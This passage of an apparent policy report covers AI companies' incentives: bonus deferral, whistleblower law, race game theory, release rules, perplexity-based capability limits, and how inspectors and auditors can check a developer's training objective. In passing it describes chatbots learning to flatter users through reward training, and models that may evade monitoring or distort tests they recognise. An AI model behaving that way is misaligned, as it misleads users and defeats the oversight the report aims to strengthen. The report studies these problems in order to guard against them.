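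Safety checks are easy to cut under such pressure. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to resist many shareholder demands, but they still need to attract investors and staff. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because the company is a public benefit corporation.

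Listing its shares also makes a company easier to hold to account. It has to publish audited accounts and its top executives' pay, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If OpenAI listed its shares and repeated to investors that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, it could face expensive lawsuits if that were false.

Stockholders can also enforce a public benefit corporation's duties more easily once the company is listed. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares to sue. In a listed one, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, at which 2% would be worth $30 billion. The lower threshold lets many more investors sue, though courts still give directors wide discretion.

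### Bonuses, deferral and clawback

A growth bonus pays a manager as soon as the growth figure rises, even if harm appears later. Deferred pay makes the manager wait for the money, and a clawback lets the company take back money it has already paid. Both are meant to make the manager bear some of the cost of later harm.

Suppose a manager can release an update now for a bonus of $100,000, or test it further and earn $80,000 with no risk of losing it. Releasing it now has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. If the company discovers the harm within four years, the manager loses the deferred part of the bonus.

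| Deferred share | Chance that the company discovers any harm | Expected bonus for the hasty release | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $100,000 | release now |
| Half | 100% | $85,000 | release now |
| All | 100% | $70,000 | test further |
| All | 50% | $85,000 | release now |

Deferring a bonus works here only if the company defers more than two-thirds of it and finds most of the harm. The second condition would often fail for flattering advice, because its harm is hard to detect.

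Banks have tested these ideas since the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2014, the European Union has capped many bankers' bonuses at the level of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agree. In *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks made up for the cap by raising executives' fixed pay. They found no reduction in the banks' risk-taking, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

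Deferring pay has a better rationale than capping it, but it can also fail. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), a theoretical paper by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, finds that moderate deferral can lead managers to manage risk more carefully, while very long deferral backfires. Managers value money less the longer they have to wait for it, and the bank may respond by redesigning the pay contract. In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues found that caps and clawbacks reduced risk-taking, but less so when participants had to hit a performance target to earn a bonus. For an AI company, this suggests removing the growth target as well as delaying the reward, as the two-task model also implies.

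Governments may not keep such rules for long. The United Kingdom dropped its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023 and in 2025 cut the longest deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, partly to make its banks more competitive.

The effect of a clawback also depends on what triggers it. Wells Fargo's board took back or cancelled about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay, but only after the fake accounts had become a public scandal. Companies listed in the United States must reclaim executive bonuses that were based on misstated financial results. That rule would not apply to a bonus for a real increase in daily users, however the company achieved it.

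#### Pay at AI developers

Microsoft provides a precedent for linking pay to a kind of safety. After serious security failures, it announced in 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. This rewards protecting customers from attackers, but not giving honest advice or encouraging healthy use. Facebook came closer to rewarding user welfare in 2019, when it told staff that bonuses would depend partly on progress on major social issues. That aim was so broad that managers could easily have claimed success without changing what the ranking system maximised.

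Shares can matter more than bonuses at a fast-growing AI company, and employees who hold them gain from anything that raises its value. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may have backed him for other reasons, but the deal gave them a financial interest in his return. ABC News reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. This reduces their personal gain from growth, but it doesn't change the metrics the company's product teams are told to raise.

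An investigator should ask for the formula behind product managers' bonuses as well as executives' pay. A useful reform would remove return visits and usage from that formula, then defer part of the bonus until the company has surveyed users or reviewed a random sample of conversations. Managers who ran the survey would have a reason to choose questions that produce favourable answers.

### Reporting a problem or leaving

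Employees often know about a harmful target long before a regulator does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain staff who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what has happened.

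SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who reported that a return-rate target was making a chatbot more flattering would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't protect employees who talk to a newspaper, as OpenAI employees did about the GPT-4o update.

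California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. From July 2027, this protection should cover reports that a companion chatbot breaks Adam's Law. It would also cover staff who report violations of a rule on what companies may optimise, but not those who report a harmful target that is lawful.

Companies can also use pay to keep people quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. A regulator that encourages clawbacks should make sure companies can't use them to silence employees.

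On 8 October 2026, soon after David Robinson left OpenAI, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that skilled staff speed up a company's work and make it look more responsible than it is, and that people outside can criticise the company more freely and help regulators who lack technical expertise.

The main danger is that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and are most likely to push for improvement, are often the first to leave, as the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If OpenAI's researchers had resigned before September, fewer people might have objected to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Replacements who cared less about safety could make the products worse even if hiring them slowed the company down.

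The revolt of November 2023 shows that a collective threat to leave can be powerful, although employees used it then to restore a chief executive. A company can absorb a few resignations much more easily. Whether someone should stay depends largely on whether managers act on their objections, so it would help employees to keep a record of the launches they questioned and what happened next. Employees have a good reason to stay if their warnings have delayed a release, but they may do more good by leaving if managers have repeatedly ignored them.

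## Setting common conditions for release

Employees who persuade their own company to delay a release may not slow the field, because rivals can carry on. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, no rule made Anthropic or Google wait too, so the delay put only OpenAI at a disadvantage. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own. This view also suits the companies, because it makes someone else responsible for their haste. Game theory can help check whether it is right.

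### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

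A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it. But the cut also adds d to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when:

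s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in second place, and it chooses:

s = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1

In other words, the leader can spend its lead on safety, but no more than that if enmity is at its highest. With μ set to 1, the average chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know everything |
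|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also rises when teams know more about the state of the race, because a leader who knows that the race is close has little room for safety precautions. The risk falls if capability varies more between teams, since skill then matters more than cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people also develop AI less safely when they fall behind.

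These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that safety measures always slow a team down, and that a disaster hurts all the teams equally. But AI companies today share a market, and many faults hurt mainly the company that sold the product or its customers. The model therefore fits the loss of control over a very powerful system better than a chatbot that flatters its users. Competition can still discourage companies from guarding against flattery, though, because users tend to prefer flattering chatbots.

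### Two companies and a testing requirement

A smaller example shows what a common rule changes. It simplifies the game in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where teams choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster.

Suppose two companies compete for sales worth $100 million in each generation of models. Each can test its model fully, at a cost of $5 million, or release it early. If both make the same choice, they split the market. If only one releases early, it takes 80%. Each early release has a 20% chance of causing an accident that wipes out both companies' sales for that generation. Their expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

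| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 45, B 45 | A 11, B 64 |
| A releases early | A 64, B 11 | A 32, B 32 |

A and B each earn more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and expect $32 million each, although they would expect $45 million each if both tested. If A alone tests, the chance of an accident falls from 36% to 20%, but this costs A $21 million.

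Suppose a government requires both companies to test and fines either one that doesn't. If the expected fine is more than $21 million, each company does better by testing, whatever the other does. A regulator who catches half the offenders would need to set the fine above $42 million. With an expected fine between $19 million and $21 million, each company would test only if it thought the other would. Both companies gain $13 million from an effective rule, so it can make sense for them to ask for one.

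However, a race to release doesn't always need regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a model of this kind to examine when skipping precautions does harm. In the example, if the risk from each early release were below about 5%, the companies would earn more if both released early than if both tested. Users might still want the tests, because the table doesn't include the harm an accident would do to them.

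### When cooperation is rational without a law

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem, one in which each company acting sensibly for itself leaves them all worse off. They argue that companies can escape it if the incentives change, and they identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the others will cooperate
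- a larger gain when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when others don't
- a smaller gain from taking advantage of a cautious rival
- a worse result when nobody cooperates.

Suppose each early release carried a 50% risk of an accident instead of 20%. If its rival tested, a company would expect $45 million from testing and $40 million from releasing early. If its rival released early, it would expect $5 million from testing and $12.5 million from releasing early too. Each company should then test if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. A believable promise to test is enough to give each company that confidence, so inspections that make such promises believable are worth paying for.

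Repetition also helps companies keep an agreement to test. At the original 20% risk, a company that breaks the agreement gains $19 million once, but loses $13 million on every later generation if its rival never cooperates again. Keeping the agreement pays if each company values the next generation at least 60% as much as the present one and can see when the other cheats. It stops paying if the winner of this generation expects to dominate all later ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) would address that case by having companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, so that losing the race costs them less.

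*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where two firms choose their speed at every moment. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. Higher risk, faster progress in safety research and more patient firms all favour slowing down together. But safety research alone doesn't solve the problem, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

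*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make joint slowing harder to sustain in that sort of model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The difference is whether there is an agreement to enforce. A company that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry if there is no agreement, but under an agreement it can use the same information to check whether the rival is keeping its word. This supports publishing progress alongside a commitment, rather than instead of one.

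### Four ways to bind every company

| Tool | Example | What it does to an early release | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | forbids it until a regulator agrees | use the model internally without releasing it |
| Minimum testing period | 60 days with the final version | makes every company wait as long | start the clock on an unfinished version |
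| Capability limit | OpenAI's proposal | stops every company at the same level | improve abilities that the limit doesn't measure |
| Voluntary agreement | White House accord | costs the company some trust | interpret the promise narrowly |

#### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary commitment to internal controls, oversight by company boards, and audits, including some by outsiders. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) adds that the signatories did not rule out legislation.

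The accord mostly concerns how each company supervises itself, and doesn't make one company's release depend on conditions that bind the rest. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In the two-company example, the accord would change a company's best choice only if breaking it cost that company more than $21 million in lost trust or future regulation. The accord may still help by making promises easier to compare, the first factor Askell and colleagues list.

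Secrecy weakens this benefit, because companies and the public can't easily tell who has kept to terms they can't read. The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was confidential.

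#### The three bills in Congress

None of the three main proposals was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Requiring approval for a model and having the power to block it differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay the release. If the regulator only has the power to block dangerous models, the company can go ahead unless the regulator finds a reason to stop it. Approval is therefore better at preventing hasty releases, but it makes the regulator's own delays much more harmful.

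Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government act against a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have no common safety threshold to meet.

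The SAFE AI Act, whose liability clause would cover harm to third parties, goes further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Transformer reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These evaluators could examine models that a company uses but hasn't released, which a rule about release alone wouldn't cover.

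The bills focus on severe dangers, so an update like the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably pass. To prevent that, a legislature would have to add ordinary harms to the conditions for release, for example by setting a maximum rate of flattery on a test that the regulator keeps secret.

#### Minimum testing periods

A minimum testing period is the simplest remedy for the shortened testing at OpenAI, because no company can gain by giving its testers less time than its rivals do. Applying it does not require judging whether a model is safe. However, it does not guarantee good testing, and a company could hand over an early version, wait 60 days and then release a different one. The period should therefore start when testers receive the final version with the access they need, and restart after any substantial change.

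### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Their suggested measure, perplexity, comes from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call loss. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5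 to below 0.8 for the company's newest models. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. A developer measures loss after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. So loss does not capture the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems.

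Kaplan supported this with scores from Anthropic's internal index of capability, which 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, sets out:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this stage of training has its own alignment problems. A model that learns from rewards can learn to please whatever gives them, as chatbots trained on users' approval did. A badly chosen limit on pace could therefore increase the kind of training that makes commercial rewards harmful.

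A company could also change the score without changing the model. Suppose a model's loss is 0.88 on ordinary web pages and 1.10 on difficult technical writing. If technical writing makes up 10% of the test, the model scores 0.902 and fails to meet a minimum loss of 0.91. If the share rises to 20%, the same model scores 0.924 and passes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A neutral body would have to hold a common set of texts and run the test itself.

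Even an accurate score doesn't show what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who wanted to stop models just short of a dangerous ability would not know which score to set as the limit.

Pachocki did, however, propose limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the objections apply fully only to perplexity used alone. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and perplexity reflects those gains in the first stage of training. Epoch AI, a research group, has criticised limits on computing power because they too can miss improvements from later training. According to 极客慢生活, Kaplan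 would also measure a model's tendency to evade monitoring and its abilities once all its training is complete. Those measures assess the danger more directly, though a model that recognises a test could distort them.

### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone are not a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, even where safety is at stake.

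The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Industries often write technical standards together, so a shared method for testing models is probably lawful. An agreement not to release anything before June, or above a certain capability, restricts competition much more directly. Companies could each announce a limit independently, but if one says it will stop only if the others do, and they then stop, a court might infer an agreement.

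The president's support would not necessarily protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not rely on federal officials' informal approval, because Congress had set a specific procedure for getting immunity. The White House accord is not an act of Congress either, and it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

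European Union law is more flexible. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2000 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines. AI companies would have to show that their agreement meets the same conditions. That would be easier for a two-month test than for an indefinite pause.

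The simplest solution is for a legislature to set the condition itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. They can also lobby for that law together. If Congress preferred to let them negotiate, it could exempt agreements on testing and capability limits from antitrust law, but not agreements on prices, customers or pay. It could require an official to approve each agreement and attend the meetings, let any developer join, and set an expiry date. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under certain voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored and approved.

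### What delay costs

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a new model could prevent 1% of those deaths from the day of its release, a three-month delay would lead to about 150,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. Testing would justify that delay only if it prevented at least as many deaths, for example by reducing the chance of an accident that would kill 15 million people by one percentage point. The same reasoning applies to income. If the model would add $40 billion a year, the delay would cost $10 billion.

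These figures overstate what a delay takes away, because people who wait still have the previous model and miss only the improvement. Some benefits would also take time to arrive, since a new drug would need clinical trials however quickly a model found it. The calculation is still useful because it requires a regulator to state how much risk an extra month of testing removes. If testers rarely find anything after the sixth week, a six-month minimum is hard to defend.

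Critics also fear that the rules would protect large companies. A $5 million test is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 50% for one that earns $10 million. Duties that vary with a developer's size, as in the original FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem, but they could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do would be safer. Capability limits instead help smaller companies, which can catch up while the leader waits.

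The hardest objection is that a national law would not fully constrain foreign rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An American law could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop their development, and it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

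*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and racing makes opponents more likely to race. The model by Armstrong and colleagues adds a reason for the leader to use some of its lead to improve safety, since the lead doesn't make anyone safer otherwise.

Some rules use up more of the lead over foreign rivals than others. A company can work on its next model while testers examine the current one, so a two-month test needn't add another two months of delay with every generation. A capability limit stops that work, and a foreign rival could eventually overtake. Governments could let the limit lapse if a rival passed it, but they would first need a reliable way to measure the rival's models, and scores that each developer calculates on its own texts don't provide one.

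## Checking that the objective has changed

A law, a settlement or a voluntary promise can commit a company to stop optimising for a measure such as return visits. An inspector then has to find out whether the company has changed what its system learns from or only its paperwork. Records can leave things out, and a chatbot can pass a test for reasons that won't last, so the inspector needs to examine both the records and the test results and see whether they agree.

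### The inspection

1. Turn the promise into a prediction. If a company has stopped rewarding return visits, its chatbot might be expected to end fewer answers with a reason to come back tomorrow.
2. Obtain four records from before and after the change: the metrics that managers consult before a launch, the reward signals with their weights, the A/B tests whose results managers overruled, and the criteria for the pay of everyone involved in those decisions.
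3. Check whether anything on the new lists could do the work of the metric that the company removed.
4. Test the old and new versions independently, through ordinary accounts and with questions that the company hasn't seen.
5. Compare the records with the behaviour.

A signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Suppose a company cuts the weight on users' approval from 50% to 10% and gives the other 90% to accuracy. If approval scores vary ten times as much as accuracy scores from one answer to the next, approval still has slightly more influence, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. The inspector should therefore ask about both weight and variation.

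Tests in which two goals conflict show which one managers put first. Suppose a company ran 60 tests in a year, and in 12 of them one version brought more return visits while the other had more approval from users later. If managers launched the version with more return visits in 11 of those 12, return visits are still the objective, whatever the written policy. If the company never measured later approval, it can't show that it gave approval any priority.

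| Records | Behaviour | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed | changed | the objective has probably changed | repeat the test after later updates |
| changed | the same | a substitute metric, or the effects of earlier training | look for the substitute and ask whether the company retrained the model |
| the same | changed | new instructions or filters hide the behaviour | test the model without them |
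| the same | the same | the company has not acted | enforce the rule |

Removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the company lied about removing it. Behaviour can also improve without any change to the reward. For example, OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery changed the standing instructions but not the trained model.

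Companies may object that reward weights are trade secrets, but an inspector can read them on the company's premises and publish only her conclusion. Companies may also make the stronger objection that only the product's behaviour matters to users. However, an inspector can test only for faults she has thought of, and a bad reward can keep producing new ones.

### Questions to put to the company

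Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, lists more than 30 questions for AI companies. Five of the questions are directly relevant to the objective. The answers below are invented.

| Question, in brief | Satisfactory answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you run A/B tests of more and less sycophantic versions, and how did use change? | every result, with the version that you launched | "We test many versions to improve the experience." |
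| Does user growth, revenue per user or messages per user affect the pay of the executives responsible? | the bonus formula before and after the change | "Safety is everyone's job here." |
| How do you separate accuracy from user satisfaction in training? | each signal, its weight and how widely it varies | "We balance a range of signals." |
| Who authorised the release? | a name, a date and the testers' objections | "It passed our usual review." |
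| What did you change after finding the fault? | the changes to data, rewards and tests, with rates of flattery before and after | "We have strengthened our guardrails." |

Satisfactory answers contain something the inspector can check, even if it embarrasses the company. She can also ask a product manager and an engineer who trains the model the same question separately, then ask for the documents behind any difference between their answers. Most of these questions would also suit OpenAI's advertising pledges, with "ad clicks" replacing "approval".

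After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, which was specific and against its own interest. Its list of remedies was much vaguer, and included "refining core training techniques and system prompts". Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them, so outsiders could not tell whether it had done everything it promised.

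### Why the auditor's own incentives matter

An auditor may have a commercial reason not to press these questions. If a developer pays it $2 million a year and is likely to renew for five years, one unwelcome report could cost the auditor most of $10 million. The auditor loses nothing by being lenient unless somebody checks its work.

The White House accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could therefore audit safety controls it had helped to design, or agree to examine so little that customers mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but an experiment on factory pollution supports the concern about incentives.

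### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another way of organising audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study.

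The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report showed.
- **Checking:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
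- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

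The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also widened the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

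The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them. Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither auditors nor officials could choose the assignments.

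#### What could carry over to AI

A regulator could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign them at random and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. Checking their work would be easier than checking pollution audits in Gujarat, where pollution could change between two visits. Developers would have to keep a frozen copy of each audited model so that a second team could put the same questions to it.

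Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder because there are few developers and few people able to audit them, and some of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, and AI audits would probably need assignments that long too.

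Gujarat's pollution audits met two conditions that audits of engagement or flattery do not yet meet. First, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and auditors knew how to measure it. Without an agreed test for flattery, two honest teams could get different results, and there would be no basis for paying auditors for accuracy. Second, the regulator could punish a plant after a bad report. About 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. Without penalties, more truthful audits might not change the product at all. Gujarat's industry had gone to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator did nothing with the reports.

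### Audits now in force or agreed

| Duty | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | the developer | whether safety controls work |
| Illinois's SB 315, yearly from 2028 | probably the developer | probably compliance with safety duties |
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly | the platform, under rules on independence | compliance with the act, including risk assessments |

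None of these duties clearly requires an auditor to establish what a product team or a training run is maximising.

Under the accord, the outside auditor checks the controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment. According to Mascellino, the risks named in the accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. A company could treat flattery as a failure of alignment, but it is not required to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have agreed to hire them a month before minimum internal standards for the controls are due, so an auditor could start work with no standard to apply.

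Illinois has the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law resembles those in New York and California, which centre on published safety frameworks, so its audits are more likely to check whether a developer follows its framework than whether it rewards long conversations.

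The Digital Services Act goes furthest, requiring the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an audit every year and publish the report. The auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years running or accept a fee that depends on the result. Auditors can test algorithms, so they may find out what a ranking system maximises. But the act doesn't prescribe an objective, so a platform that maximises viewing time can still pass if it has adequately assessed and reduced the risks.

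The act also gives approved researchers a legal right to platforms' data for studying risks to society. Belli, who worked on the access rules, explains that voluntary access isn't enough because platforms can withdraw it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023. A similar right would matter even more for chatbots. Researchers can collect public social media posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outside researchers have to persuade users to donate theirs.

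### How a company can comply in form only

**A company can keep its old metric under a new name.** A team that gives up "daily active users" might adopt "habitual value", which counts people who use the product on five days a week. The inspector can apply both metrics to A/B tests that the company ran before the change. If the same version wins on both metrics in nearly every test, the company has only renamed its objective.

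If bonuses depend on a survey of whether users think their time was well spent, the survey becomes a target and Goodhart's law applies to it too. A company could raise its score by asking users straight after a warm exchange with the chatbot, or by training the chatbot to produce such exchanges. The inspector should run her own survey of a random sample of users a week later, and also measure something outside the product. If the company's score has risen by ten points while hers hasn't moved, the product has probably only become better at raising the company's score.

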